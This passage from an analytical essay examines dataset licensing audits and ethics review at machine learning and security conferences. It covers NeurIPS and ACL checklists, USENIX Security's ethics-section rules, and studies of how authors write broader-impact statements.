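| More permissive than the audit found | 29% | 27% | 16% |
| Restricted datasets labelled as open to commercial use | 58 | 122 | 7 |

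After the audit, only 31% of the datasets still had no known licence, so many of the licences missing from the sites did exist. The third row overstates the problem, because it counts a blank as "more permissive" whenever the creators had restricted the data. It was rarer for a site to list a licence that was more permissive than the real one, but on Hugging Face this still affected more than a quarter of the restricted datasets. A common cause was that contributors saw a licence for the code in a GitHub repository and assumed it covered the data.

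The audit covers text datasets from 2023 and earlier, and creators were already licensing a larger share of them by the end of that period. Only 12% of the datasets released in 2023 had no licence, compared with roughly 50% to 80% in the years before 2022. Licences seem less common across Hugging Face as a whole. Jewitt and colleagues (2025) classified licences for 90,469 of its 364,917 datasets, which suggests that about three-quarters had no licence label.

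Their 2026 audit searched the repositories of datasets and models labelled MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD-3-Clause (another permissive licence) for the licence text and a copyright notice. It covered only those they could trace into working applications. The text was missing for 96.5% of 1,015 datasets and 95.8% of 4,077 models. Only 2.3% of the datasets and 3.2% of the models had both the text and a notice, compared with 74.2% of the applications. Large organisations did no better, with 7 complete packages out of 462.

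Jewitt and colleagues warn that without these files, reuse may fall outside the licence and expose people to lawsuits. That seems rather pessimistic, because an owner who labels a dataset "MIT" has presumably chosen to share it, and a user can find the standard text in seconds. The missing copyright notice is a bigger nuisance, because users have to preserve it and cannot reliably guess whose name belongs there. For item 12, authors who release something should therefore include the licence file and their names, since choosing a label from a menu adds neither to the package.

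Researchers disagree about what a missing licence means. Mahari and colleagues argue that creators who attach no licence have imposed no conditions, so developers can often treat the data as commercially usable, depending on the country and how much risk they will accept. The 2026 audit says that default copyright applies, so nobody but the owner has permission to use the data. The audit's view is safer for anyone who wants to republish the data, but Mahari and colleagues' view is more plausible for training, where a US developer might rely on fair use, an exception to copyright that courts apply case by case. Both NeurIPS and the ACL accept "we were unable to find the license" as a justification for answering "no". That answer is honest, but it doesn't give the authors any right to redistribute the data.

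### The guidelines point to a closed website

For help with popular datasets, the April 2026 copy of the NeurIPS checklist guidelines recommends the curated licences and licensing guide on Papers with Code, a website that linked papers to code, datasets and results. ICML recommended the same pages in 2024.

Papers with Code no longer exists in that form. Its owner, Meta, closed it on 24 or 25 July 2025, according to CodeSOTA's *Papers with Code · Shutdown record*. CodeSOTA hopes to succeed the site, so it is not a disinterested source, but *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (2026) also dates the disappearance to mid-2025. It describes some of the lost information, including records of datasets and their benchmarks, as not fully recoverable. In 2026 a Hugging Face engineer announced a revival, but nielz_r's *Reviving Papers with Code* describes it mainly as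 a way to track the best results in each field, which does not replace a curated list of licences.

The loss matters because Papers with Code was the most accurate of the three sites in the 2023 audit. It often listed no licence for a dataset, but it very rarely listed a restricted dataset as open to commercial use. NeurIPS should replace the link with instructions for tracing a licence to the dataset's creators. For text collections, it could also recommend the Data Provenance Explorer, a searchable tool that Mahari and colleagues released with their audit. It produces a summary of sources and licences that authors can paste into their documentation. This helps when a project combines hundreds of datasets and nobody will write a datasheet for each.

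### One dataset, two licences

Suppose a group builds a benchmark of medical questions from two sources. The background passages come from Wikipedia, under the Creative Commons licence CC BY-SA. Anyone may adapt them, even commercially, if they credit the source and release the adaptation on the same terms ("share-alike"). The questions come from a set of practice exams that Hugging Face lists under the MIT licence. The group learns from the creators' own page that the MIT licence covers only their code. The questions are under CC BY-NC-SA, which is also share-alike but forbids commercial use.

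The group wants to rewrite each passage and question into a single text. Wikipedia's licence would require the result to allow commercial use, but the exam licence would require it to forbid commercial use, so no single licence satisfies both. Choosing the stricter one would violate Wikipedia's terms, even though it seems responsible, and choosing MIT would violate both. Mahari and colleagues found that people who repackage data often replace share-alike licences with stricter or more permissive ones.

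The group could ask the exam creators for separate permission, which is realistic if one university owns the questions, though asking every Wikipedia contributor is not. It could replace the exams with a source under compatible terms. Or it could publish the passages and questions as separate files, each under its original licence, with a third file matching each question to its passage. Share-alike conditions apply to adaptations, and placing two works side by side does not normally create an adaptation.

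If the group keeps the files separate, it could answer item 12 like this:

> Yes. Section 3 cites both sources, with versions. The Wikipedia passages remain under CC BY-SA 4.0 and the exam questions under CC BY-NC-SA 4.0, in separate files with their own licence texts and credits.

For item 13, it could write:

> Yes. The datasheet in Appendix B lists the origin and licence of each file, describes how we paired the files, and states that the exam questions are for non-commercial use only.

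On the ACL form, the same facts answer B1 and B2. For B3, the group should add whether the exam creators intended their questions for testing AI systems, because a licence can permit uses the creators didn't intend. Version numbers are worth including because creators sometimes change a licence after release.

If the group has already published a merged version under MIT, the truthful answer to item 12 is "no". Admitting the violation does not fix it, so the group should also take down the merged version, publish the separate files and explain the change.

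The group may also want to stop people from using the benchmark to certify chatbots as safe for patients. It cannot add that ban to the Wikipedia passages, because CC BY-SA, like the GPL, does not allow extra restrictions. It cannot add the ban to the exam questions either. The NeurIPS Code asks for limits on use in the licence, but adding them here would break someone else's licence. The group can put a warning against this use in the datasheet, though the warning would have no legal force, and can attach a behavioural-use licence only to material it wrote itself.

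## Who reads the answers, and what can happen to a paper?

Suppose the team with the persuasive health model and the 500,000 scraped images submits its paper to NeurIPS 2026. On item 11 it gives the weak answer, which cites a licence against harmful use and an unexplained filter. The checklist is in the same PDF as the paper, so every reviewer receives the answer. The team can expect a desk rejection if it forgets the checklist. Otherwise, what happens next depends mostly on whether a reviewer takes an interest.

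### From the form to a decision at NeurIPS

Reviewers don't have to check the answers. In its 2026 handbook, NeurIPS tells them to "feel free" to use the checklist as a tool and reminds them that a "no" is typically not a ground for rejection. Authors may put the discussion of harm that an answer cites in the supplementary material, which reviewers don't have to read.

Harm can still affect the score. Reviewers must say whether the authors adequately addressed the limitations and implications of their work, then rate the paper from 1 to 6. According to the handbook, a 5 or a 6 requires "no unaddressed ethical considerations", while unaddressed ones can justify a 1. NeurIPS also tells reviewers to reward authors for being open about possible harm, which protects only authors who describe the risk.

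An honest "no" to item 10 should not hurt a paper on a generic optimiser. If a paper has an obvious misuse, however, a "no" shows the reviewer that the discussion is missing. Under the handbook, that omission, rather than the answer itself, can lead to a request for revision or to rejection. An N/A carries the same risk. The safest course is to answer "yes" and cite a thin paragraph, so the process rewards authors more for having an answer than for its quality.

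A reviewer who has a serious concern and wants expert advice can flag the paper for ethics review under one or more of eight subjects. The health team's paper might be flagged under "Data privacy, copyright, and consent", because of the patients' faces, and "Deception and harassment", because of vaccine disinformation. NeurIPS reserves this step for concerns that would justify rejection if they proved true, and asks reviewers not to lower their score in the meantime. If the breach is already clear, reviewers should tell the area chair instead of requesting an ethics review.

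Ethics reviewers then write comments, which the authors, the other reviewers and the area chair can read. In its reply, the team could promise to give the weights only to vetted researchers and to blur the faces. It cannot submit a revised paper at this stage, so the reviewers have to judge the promised changes without seeing them. Ethics reviewers cannot reject the paper. The ordinary reviewers and the area chair take their comments into account, and in extreme cases the program chairs may reject a paper on ethical grounds regardless of its scientific quality. If NeurIPS accepts the paper, it expects the team to revise it in response to the comments, but the handbook has no step in which ethics reviewers check the final version.

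In its 2023 reviewer guidelines, NeurIPS says ethics review is mainly meant to give authors critical feedback, and says it would reject only papers that had "grossly violated" its principles.

The penalties for breaching the Code of Ethics are much harsher. NeurIPS can investigate at any time, even after the conference. It can then remove offenders from the reviewing system, revoke a paper's publication, name the authors to other conferences, inform their institutions and impose sanctions at future meetings. A vague checklist answer is hardly a breach of the Code, so the health team's weak answer would probably draw a critical comment at worst. But if the team underpaid its crowdworkers, NeurIPS could revoke the paper's publication.

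### Many flags and few rejections

NeurIPS began ethics review in 2020 with thirteen papers. It rejected four on ethical grounds and accepted seven on conditions, such as a clearer discussion of risks or the removal of a problematic dataset. Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021) report in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* that the conference rejected one paper on ethical grounds in 2021 and accepted a few conditionally. Most of the issues that ethics reviewers found did not prevent publication.

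NeurIPS flagged 36 times as many papers in 2022 as in 2020. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2023 Ethics Review Process* (Chen, Mackey and Poland, 2023) reports 474 flagged papers in 2022, or 4.37% of submissions, and 502 in 2023, or 3.77%. Most of the increase between 2020 and 2022 must come from a wider review process, because research can't have become that much more troubling in two years.

Many flagged papers had no apparent ethical issue. In its own account of 2022, NeurIPS counts 419 flagged papers in the main track and 81 in the datasets and benchmarks track, a total of 500, which is slightly more than the later figure. No issue was apparent in 103 of the main-track papers, about a quarter, or in 50 of the dataset papers, well over half. The other 31 dataset papers had confirmed problems. The issues in that track included consent, biometric data and web scraping.

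Only five papers were rejected on ethical grounds in the first two years, but that count understates the effect of ethical concerns. If a reviewer gives a paper a 2 partly because it ignores an obvious misuse, and the paper is then rejected for its low average score, nobody counts that as an ethical rejection. The count also leaves out harmful papers if no reviewer noticed the harm, so we can't tell from it whether dangerous papers are rare or the process misses them.

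Ethics reviewer capacity is also a problem. Chen and colleagues report that 396 people agreed to serve as ethics reviewers in 2023 and 76 volunteered for urgent cases. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports 21,575 submissions to the main program in 2025. At the 2023 flagging rate, about 800 of those would be flagged.

NAACL had a higher rate of flags in 2021, the year before its chairs introduced the ACL checklist. NAACL reports that reviewers went through a set of ethics questions and sent 143 of 1,797 main-track papers (8%) to the ethics committee. The committee's chairs first removed papers that reviewers seemed to have flagged by mistake. NAACL's *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* reports that seven papers were accepted conditionally and that one of these was eventually rejected. Most of the conditions were about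 the treatment of human participants, ethics board protocols and whether data collection had followed websites' terms of service. Authors could usually settle such matters with a clarification, but a worry about disinformation seems harder to settle that way.

### The ACL punishes blanks and false answers

On the ACL's form, an author who answers "yes" must name the section of the paper with the information, and one who answers "no" must explain why or supply what is missing. ACL Rolling Review desk-rejects submissions that systematically fail to do either, but a justified "no" is not a ground for rejection. Reviewers should treat the answers as one factor in their evaluation, whereas NeurIPS invites its reviewers to use the form but leaves the choice to them.

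The section numbers make a "yes" easy to check, since a reviewer who reads that Section 7 discusses risks can turn to that section and see. ACL Rolling Review also warns that incorrect or misleading answers can lead to desk rejection. This is meant to encourage true answers as well as complete ones, but it depends on someone noticing the false ones.

Completed forms have been published since EMNLP 2025, so many more people can check the answers. Someone who wants to use a dataset can compare the form's claims about consent with the paper and the data itself. A paper that has already appeared can't be desk-rejected, so the pressure is then on the authors' reputation, much as Hecht and colleagues imagined in 2018. That pressure works only if people read the forms, and it doesn't apply to rejected papers, whose forms stay private.

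NeurIPS publishes its forms too, since the final PDF of an accepted paper must include the checklist. It also publishes the reviews and the discussion with the authors, so readers can see whether a reviewer challenged the answer on safeguards and what the authors promised in response.

### How security conferences came to ethics review

Security researchers have dealt with these questions for longer, because they often attack real systems and then publish how they did it. Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (*Reflection, Education, Consistency*, 2026) studied the four leading security conferences: USENIX Security, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P), ACM CCS and NDSS. They read 99 calls for papers going back to 1998, 12 messages from program chairs and 37 review forms from 2019 onwards. They also interviewed 20 researchers, of whom half were junior and half had chaired a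 program, track or ethics committee.

The conferences added ethics to their calls for papers gradually. USENIX Security added a single sentence in 2013, NDSS followed in 2015, and the other two in 2017. In 2022 IEEE S&P and USENIX Security set up research ethics committees, partly in response to a scandal over a 2021 paper known as "Hypocrite Commits", which IEEE S&P had accepted. The researchers had deliberately submitted vulnerable code to the Linux kernel without consent. Nine interviewees brought up the scandal, although one senior researcher thought it had only sped up a change already under way.

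Hantke and colleagues also searched papers published between 2000 and 2024 for terms such as "review board" and "ethical concerns". These terms were largely absent until the late 2000s, but by 2024 they appeared in 22.3% of papers, from 16.5% at ACM CCS to 28.3% at USENIX Security. One matching term was enough to count a paper, so the figure doesn't measure how well papers discussed ethics. Some of the growth may also come from more research on human participants, where such language is routine. Still, the count suggests that most authors at these conferences were not used to writing about ethics.

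The committees work much like ethics review at NeurIPS. A reviewer flags a paper, one or two committee members read it and question the authors through the submission site, and the program chairs decide. (ACM CCS has no committee, so track chairs do this work.) Interviewees valued the committees but worried that reviewers absorbed in technical details would fail to flag some papers. One suggested that committees also read a random sample, and Hantke and colleagues recommend this where committees can't read every paper. NeurIPS can miss papers for the same reason, but it is better placed to catch them because it has authors' completed checklists. It could, for example, sample papers whose authors release a model and answer N/A on safeguards.

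Most interviewees considered the power to reject essential, even for papers with impressive results. One former chair argued that without it, people inclined to act unethically would have no incentive to stop. A junior researcher disagreed, arguing that publishing a dangerous finding lets many people work on a fix. Conferences have occasionally compromised by printing a statement about the ethical controversy on a paper's first page. Interviewees were divided on this approach, and preprints usually circulate without the statement. Rejection does not always prevent publication either, since one interviewee had seen a paper rejected on ethical grounds at one of the four conferences and accepted at another.

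### USENIX Security makes the section compulsory

In 2025 USENIX Security became the first of the four to require an ethics section in every paper. Authors got one extra page to share between this section and a statement on open science. They also had to attest in the submission system that they had read the guidelines, that they believed their research and their next steps were ethical, and that the paper included the section.

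USENIX rejected over 20% of submissions in the first cycle, mainly for missing ethics sections, Hantke and colleagues report. *An Analysis of the Peer Review Process in Security* (Doupé, 2025) quotes the chairs' totals for breaches of any submission policy: 350 of 2,385 papers over the year, with 245 in the first cycle and 105 in the second. Together, these figures imply that the rate in the second cycle was at most about 9%. Authors evidently learned to include the section, even though USENIX had by then begun to require a separate section with a set title.

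If missing sections account for even half of the 245, USENIX Security rejected over 120 papers for this reason in one cycle. NeurIPS rejected five on ethical grounds in its first two years of ethics review. The research in the rejected security papers was not necessarily unethical. Under the USENIX Security rule, a study of a harmless algorithm would be rejected if it had no ethics section, while a reckless experiment with the right kind of section would go on to review, where somebody might object.

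The interviewees' best argument for requiring the section is that an optional one misses authors who would never think of writing it. One interviewee said that the papers with the most ethical problems are those whose authors "don't realize that ethics is applicable". More than half of the interviewees also said that writing the section helped them reflect on their research, and one had thought about ethics more than for any other conference. Others pointed out that the section spares reviewers from guessing what the authors considered, and that a short explanation is enough when a paper raises no ethical issues.

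The interviewees mostly warned about enforcement. One program chair said that "almost anyone I've talked to hates it", mainly because of the desk rejections. Another senior researcher compared the rule to complicated password requirements, which lead people to reuse passwords and choose weaker ones. Researchers were already taking similar shortcuts, since two junior interviewees mentioned copying text from other papers or having a language model write the section. Six interviewees thought that some work, such as cryptography or analyzing code on one's own machine, needs no long discussion. Two doubted that the effort was worthwhile when so few submissions had ever raised serious concerns.

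Interviews with twenty volunteers cannot show how common these opinions or habits are. People who care about ethics were probably more likely to agree to an interview, which if anything makes the admissions about copied and machine-written text more telling. Desk-rejecting papers for a missing section does not discourage such text, because the chairs can easily see whether the section is there but not who or what wrote it.

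### Stricter in 2026, optional in 2027

| USENIX Security | What authors had to write | What the chairs could do about it |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, first cycle | An ethics discussion in the main body, on the extra page or both | Reject papers without one |
| 2025, second cycle | A separate section titled "Ethics considerations" | Reject papers without one |
| 2026 | An appendix of up to a page titled "Ethical Considerations", normally with a stakeholder analysis | Desk-reject papers if it was missing, inadequate or wrongly titled |
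| 2027, preliminary call | Nothing compulsory, but an appendix is "strongly encouraged" | Ask for more information, or reject a paper on ethical grounds |

USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2026) required authors to identify everyone the research or its publication might affect, describe the possible harms and what they had done about them, and explain why they decided both to do the work and to publish it. They could use another method if they justified it. USENIX reminded them that not publishing is sometimes the most ethical choice, and told them not to decide first and look for an argument afterwards. The final version of an accepted paper also had to include the appendix.

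This was the most ambitious requirement and the hardest to enforce evenly. A program chair with over a thousand submissions can check in seconds whether each appendix has the required title, but judging whether its analysis is adequate requires understanding the paper.

For 2027, USENIX dropped the obligation but kept the compulsory open science appendix. It expects papers that use established methods to need little ethical analysis, and wants authors and reviewers to focus on new or substantial risks. Reviewers will still evaluate the ethics of every submission. The change is awkward for ACM CCS, whose 2026 template tells authors to follow the USENIX Security 2026 policy. Half of the people Hantke and colleagues interviewed had already complained that the guidelines change every year.

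Dropping the rule will reduce copied text and pointless rejections, but authors who don't realise that ethics applies to their work can again write nothing, so USENIX now depends on reviewers to spot their papers. Hantke and colleagues want to keep a compulsory section with clear exceptions. Authors would answer four short questions about stakeholders, impacts, mitigations and the decision to proceed, and could then certify that their paper needs no further discussion. That seems better than either the 2026 or the 2027 rule, provided that a missing answer doesn't lead to rejection. In 2027 USENIX Security gives authors three extra days to upload code and data. A similar grace period for ethics statements would have saved many of the papers rejected in 2025.

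### Rules that require an action

One part of the 2026 policy, unlike the rest, required more than good writing. USENIX expected researchers to report a vulnerability to those responsible as soon as they discovered it, and to state in the paper whom they had told and what happened. A submission could be rejected if its authors had not done so and had no convincing reason for the delay. To comply, they had to contact somebody before the deadline, so the rule rewarded a change in how they handled the discovery. Reviewers could also check the account against a date and a recipient.

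The AI checklists have little like it for other kinds of harm. Authors can satisfy item 11 by describing safeguards that don't exist yet, such as a promise to vet applicants. NeurIPS could instead have authors submit the access agreement and name the person who will approve requests. The health team would then have to set up its access controls before the deadline or admit that it had none.

Even this comes after the research is done. The 2021 NAACL program chairs argued that ethics review should happen before submission, and three of the junior security researchers wanted to consult an ethics committee while they were still planning a study. At least four senior ones thought this infeasible because committees have too little time. Two senior interviewees in the study by Hantke and colleagues said it had been tried, through a service where authors could ask about the ethics of their papers.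 They said it closed because few people used it, and suggested that part of the problem was that authors whose papers need a committee's input may not have thought about ethics enough to ask.

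## What do authors answer?

The fullest record comes from 2020, the only year when NeurIPS required all authors to write a broader impact statement. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 papers in that year's proceedings. The average statement was 169 words, or about seven sentences, and the median was 138 words. The shortest was "Not applicable". The longest, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on the language model GPT-3. Some of that paper's authors had worked mainly on ethical questions such as misuse and fairness.

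Ashurst and colleagues classed 185 papers, about 10%, as opting out, meaning the authors had in effect declared the section irrelevant to their work. They assumed that anyone who wrote more than 60 words had made an attempt, and they read the 361 shorter statements themselves. They found 74 of these ambiguous and counted 45 as opt-outs. Classifying the ambiguous cases differently would put the rate anywhere between 7% and 11%, so the figure is fairly solid. But it only measures whether authors wrote something, so a hundred words on how much faster a new algorithm runs counted as taking part.

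Whether authors opted out depended much more on the paper's subject than on their employer or continent. They opted out in 25% of theory papers and 24% of optimisation papers, but in only 2% of papers on applications and 1% of those on the social aspects of machine learning. Three-quarters of the theory papers included a statement, even though NeurIPS had told authors they could write that the section did not apply if their work was very theoretical.

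Ashurst and colleagues measured tone by counting synonyms. The average statement contained 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 of "negative", and twice as many of "strength" as of "limitation". They call this a crude proxy, since an author can describe a benefit, such as a model helping hospitals, without using any of these words. Still, researchers who read the statements closely noticed the same emphasis on benefits.

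### Who is affected, and who should act

For *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) read 300 of the statements from 2020 in random order and sorted passages into themes. They stopped when further statements added little new.

They describe how specific the statements were but give no count. A few authors worked through a real case, such as the use of their method in parole decisions. Others named fields where people might apply their work but did not explain what would happen there. Some wrote that the consequences depend on the application and so are hard to discuss. One paper on removing noise from images warned that failures could cause "biases" in other systems, without making clear whether this meant statistical error or discrimination.

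In 64.3% of the statements, authors mentioned who might be affected. Nanayakkara and colleagues counted a statement even if it only named a domain such as healthcare or said that other researchers would benefit, so the figure doesn't show how many authors identified people their work could hurt.

The most common theme was efficiency, in 30% of statements, followed by bias (24%), robustness and reliability (21.3%) and privacy (19.3%). Machine learning papers usually present efficiency as a strength, and authors often treated it as good in itself without saying how society would benefit. Only 6% of statements discussed effects on the media, such as deepfakes and misinformation, which NeurIPS now gives as its first example of a harmful use.

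Authors gave advice on reducing harm less often than they described impact. About a fifth of the statements (62) included suggestions for using AI safely or effectively, 19 included suggestions on fairness, 16 on privacy and 3 on the environment. Some of this advice was very general, such as to understand an algorithm's limits. In 72 statements the authors indicated who should act, sometimes themselves but often practitioners, companies or policymakers. In another 22 they made recommendations without saying who should carry them out.

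Many statements described benefits for several sentences and ended with a brief caveat. One team ended by noting that armies might use any reinforcement learning method (one that learns by trial and reward) and added, "Our work is no exception." Authors with nothing to report often copied a sentence that NeurIPS had supplied: "This work does not present any foreseeable societal consequence."

ICML's standard sentence now serves much the same purpose. Nobody seems to have published a count of the papers that use it, although a text search would find most of them because authors must copy it word for word. Even with a count, someone would have to read the papers to learn how many had a risk worth mentioning.

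### Less than two hours' work

*Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020) surveyed 50 researchers, about three-quarters of whom had submitted a paper to NeurIPS that year. The vast majority of those who had submitted spent less than two hours on the broader impact statement, and most wrote it with their co-authors and no outside help.

More than 75% of the authors believed that nobody had considered the statements when judging papers, and almost 90% found it unclear how reviewers would assess them. Yet 43% were confident or very confident that their own statement met the requirement. Of the respondents, 92% said examples would have helped. One objected, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels," but some valued the exercise because it made them think about the effects of their research.

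The survey spread through social media, email lists and chat groups, so people with strong feelings about the requirement were probably more likely to answer, and Abuhamad and Rheault did not compare their respondents with NeurIPS authors as a whole. The short writing times also do not necessarily show a lack of effort, because some papers need less work than others. Two hours is plenty for a paragraph on a new proof about convergence rates, but not much for one on a face-recognition system, whose authors would need to find out who buys such systems and what has gone wrong with earlier ones.

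### After the statement became optional

NeurIPS replaced the compulsory section with a checklist question in 2021. In *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022) searched that year's accepted papers for phrases such as "societal impact" and "negative impact", and found a statement in 768 of them (32.9%). To see whether the search had missed any, they read 12 of the other 1,566 papers and found no discussion of social effects. With so small a sample, as many as a fifth of the remaining papers could still contain a discussion in other words, so the true share could be well above a third.

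Liu and colleagues coded 231 of the statements. NeurIPS had asked specifically about negative impacts, but authors discussed positive ones in 84 statements, sometimes exclusively. In 33 they warned of malicious users, mostly people who might make deepfakes or fake news or spy on others, although one paper mentioned biochemical weapons. In 41 they warned against using the work outside its intended setting.

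Only 26 of the 231 statements (11%) proposed a way to reduce the harm, and 5 (2.2%) described a measure the authors had already taken. One of the five described a faster approximation that reduced the environmental impact of training a large model, which the authors might well have wanted anyway. In one of the proposals, the team acknowledged that people could use its algorithm to identify minorities and discriminate against them. It proposed ensuring that the method could not be used for harm, but did not say who should do this or how.

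Liu and colleagues interpret many of these passages as a denial of control or responsibility. They count warnings about malicious users as denials too, because such warnings suggest that harm is inevitable once a bad actor appears. This seems unfair, since NeurIPS asks authors about malicious uses and some are beyond their control. The criticism is more convincing when authors tell "practitioners" to take care without further guidance. It also applies to authors who say that their paper has the same problems as others in the subfield. That may be true, but nobody works on the problems if every team says this.

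The same study covers 96 ethics reviews of 50 papers. The papers include all the accepted ones that went through ethics review in 2021 but few of the rejected ones, because the reviews of another 215 rejected papers are private. The ethics reviewers, too, asked for discussion more often than for action. 51% of the reviews recommended identifying or discussing a problem more fully, while 27% recommended steps to reduce harm. Two-thirds of the reviews asked authors to add material, and only six asked them to remove some.

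Authors replied to 56 of the reviews and accepted at least some suggestions each time. One team promised to replace an image dataset that its creators had withdrawn, and explained that it had used the dataset only because an earlier paper had.

### Three answers to item 10

Authors often answer the broader impacts question on the current NeurIPS form with a single sentence. Three recent examples show how much these sentences vary, though not how common each kind is.

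The justification for *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a paper on how similar language models' outputs are, only points to an appendix. This is acceptable, since authors are asked where the discussion is, but readers have to turn to the appendix to learn anything about the harm.

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) presents a benchmark for software that checks scientific papers for errors. Its authors wrote, "We don't see negative societal impact in this work." They could have mentioned that such software might report mistakes that researchers did not make, or that journals might rely on it too much.

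*ReviewGuard* (2026), on using language models in peer review, has the best answer of the three. It names two risks, that people might game the system by farming citations and that they might rely too heavily on automated scores, and it recommends human oversight. But under the previous item, on the code of ethics (item 9), it reports that "no ethical violations or negative societal impacts were identified". The two answers contradict each other, so a reviewer who read only item 9 would get the wrong impression.

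### What the ACL forms contain

*Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) collects 73,922 answers from 3,214 published forms from EMNLP 2025, one of the ACL's large annual conferences. Of these forms, 1,809 belong to main-track papers and 1,405 to papers in Findings, a second track for work that reviewers consider narrower or less thoroughly tested. A language model helped extract the answers. Jinnath and Zhao checked 71 papers by hand and found only three errors, so the counts should be reliable.

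Each form has 23 questions. Five are general ones, such as whether the authors used or created scientific artifacts, and the other 18 cover details. Across the main track, authors answered "yes" 57.8% of the time, "no" 11.3% and "N/A" 30.9%.

Authors answered "yes" most often on limitations, artifacts and computational experiments, and less often on A2, which asks whether they discussed potential risks, and on part D, about human participants. Jinnath and Zhao conclude that authors comply more with questions about reproducibility than with those about ethics. The comparison with part D is weak, because many papers involve no annotators or participants and their authors correctly answer N/A. A2 is better evidence, because it and the limitations question are the only two detailed questions that everyone must answer, and limitations got far more "yes" answers.

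The most striking claim in the paper is that 53% of authors dismissed the risks of their work. That figure combines two different answers:

| Answer to A2, main track | Share of forms | What the author must add |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | About 47% | The section that discusses risks |
| No | About 12% (223 forms) | An explanation |
| N/A | About 41% | Nothing |

"Dismissed" is too strong a word for either answer. An author who answers "no" admits that the paper does not discuss risks. Jinnath and Zhao describe these authors as claiming that their work has no risks, but that is a different claim, which N/A would fit better. The ACL allows authors to answer "no" if they give a reason, and an honest "no" is more useful than a "yes" that points to an irrelevant paragraph.

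N/A may also be a fair answer. The ACL expects many papers to be foundational, and a comparison of two methods for splitting words into syllables probably doesn't need to discuss surveillance. But a team that had built a generator of persuasive health messages could also choose N/A, and the two forms would look the same, so someone has to read the papers to tell them apart. Reading a random sample of 100 of the roughly 740 main-track papers marked N/A would be enough to estimate the share with a risk worth discussing to within about ten percentage points.

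N/A is also the easiest answer, since it is the only one that requires no explanation. An author who is tired, unsure or in a hurry therefore has a reason to choose it. The NeurIPS template is an exception, as it asks for a sentence or two after every answer, including N/A.

### A "yes" is not always a discussion

Some of the 47% who answered "yes" had not discussed risks. Jinnath and Zhao noticed that authors sometimes cited their limitations section for A2 when it covered only technical shortcomings, but they do not say how often. They linked the answers to the text of the cited sections but did not have time to check whether the text answered the questions. *ConfReady* (Galarnyk, Routu and colleagues, 2025), which describes a tool to help authors complete the ACL form, also cites earlier findings that self-reported answers do not always match the paper.

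Jinnath and Zhao tried a test that takes less work. They divided the number of section references on a form by the number of different sections cited, so a form with twelve references to four sections scores 3. The median was 2.25, and 132 main-track forms scored above 4, which they consider problematic. The worst had over 40 references to fewer than five sections. Such forms are tedious to check, but a high score is weak evidence of dishonesty, because one long section on the experimental setup can properly answer half a dozen questions.

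### Short, empty and contradictory answers

Authors who answer "no" to a detailed question should explain why. Jinnath and Zhao examined 2,074 of these justifications in the main track and judged 44.9% inadequate. Of the inadequate ones, 213 (about a tenth of all the justifications) were empty and 721 (about a third of all the justifications) had one to ten words.

Blank answers are a clear failure, but word count is a poor measure of the other answers. One of the paper's examples of a legitimate explanation for not discussing licences is "The artifacts are used with their original license." That answer would fail the word-count test because it has only eight words, while an answer such as "We do not believe that our work could ever harm anyone at all" would pass with thirteen. Jinnath and Zhao acknowledge that a ten-word justification can be adequate and suggest that people grade the answers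 by hand in future.

A2, the question about risks, had the highest share of empty justifications, at 17.1%. That is about 38 forms, or 2% of the main track. Only 3.1% were empty on the question about AI assistants, and Jinnath and Zhao infer that authors would rather defend their use of AI than consider the risks of their research. A simpler explanation is that "we only used it to correct grammar" is easier to write than a reason for not discussing risks, which requires admitting an omission or making an argument.

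Some forms also contained contradictory answers. An author might answer "no" to whether the work used or created any artifacts, then "yes" to whether the paper documents them. Jinnath and Zhao found at least one such contradiction in 281 main-track forms (15.5%) and in 18.1% of Findings forms, but their abstract gives 6% of all checklists. These figures cannot all be right under the same definition, because the 281 main-track forms alone are 8.7% of all checklists. They do not show how they calculated the 6%, so 15.5% is the better figure for the main track.

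Contradictions were most common in part B, which covers artifacts, where they affected 171 forms. Carelessness is a likely cause, but some authors may not have realised that "artifact" includes a dataset they downloaded. Either way, a reviewer who sees "no" at the top of a part may skip the answers below it.

Some authors had probably completed their forms before they learned that the public would see their answers, so we can't conclude that they were careless despite knowing. Jinnath and Zhao believe that authors did know when they submitted, but ACL Rolling Review announced the change on 11 June 2025 and addressed it to authors who were planning to take their reviews to EMNLP.

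Jinnath and Zhao make four recommendations:

- The form should disable the detailed questions in a part once the author has declined the general one.
- It should not accept an empty justification for a "no".
- It should enforce a minimum word count.
- Reviewers should look harder at A2, especially when the paper itself does not discuss risks.

The first two are sensible and easy to adopt, and the ACL's newer online form already lets authors skip parts that do not apply. A minimum word count would mostly produce longer versions of the same answers. The last is the most valuable, but it adds work for reviewers who already have too much to read. None of the four directly addresses N/A, the answer that 41% of authors gave on risks. Requiring authors to explain an N/A on A2 in one sentence would help more than any minimum word count.

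### Recognising a danger and acting on it

Authors who do describe a risk often don't say how to mitigate it. The clearest evidence comes from research on AI agents that attack computer systems, where misuse is hard to overlook. For *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Andreas Happe and Jürgen Cito audited 54 papers that presented and tested such agents. They found 35 through a database of published research and 19 more, mostly preprints, by following citations to two early papers. The current version covers work from 2023 to mid-2026.

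The two researchers assessed each paper on eleven points drawn from the Menlo Report, a set of ethical principles for computer security research, and the 2026 rules of the security conferences. The points include whether authors recognised dual use, protected their own experiment and offered advice to defenders. Happe scored the papers, two language models repeated the scoring, and both researchers reviewed every disagreement.

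57% of the papers (31) recognised dual use, but only 15% (8) reported a concrete countermeasure. Concrete countermeasures included restricting access for security reasons, reporting a vulnerability and giving defenders advice specific to language models. Counting generic advice, such as ordinary system hardening, raises the share to about a third. Papers that recognised dual use were much more likely to offer at least generic advice (52% against 9%). They were also more likely to report a concrete measure (23% against 4%), but with so few papers that difference could be due to chance.

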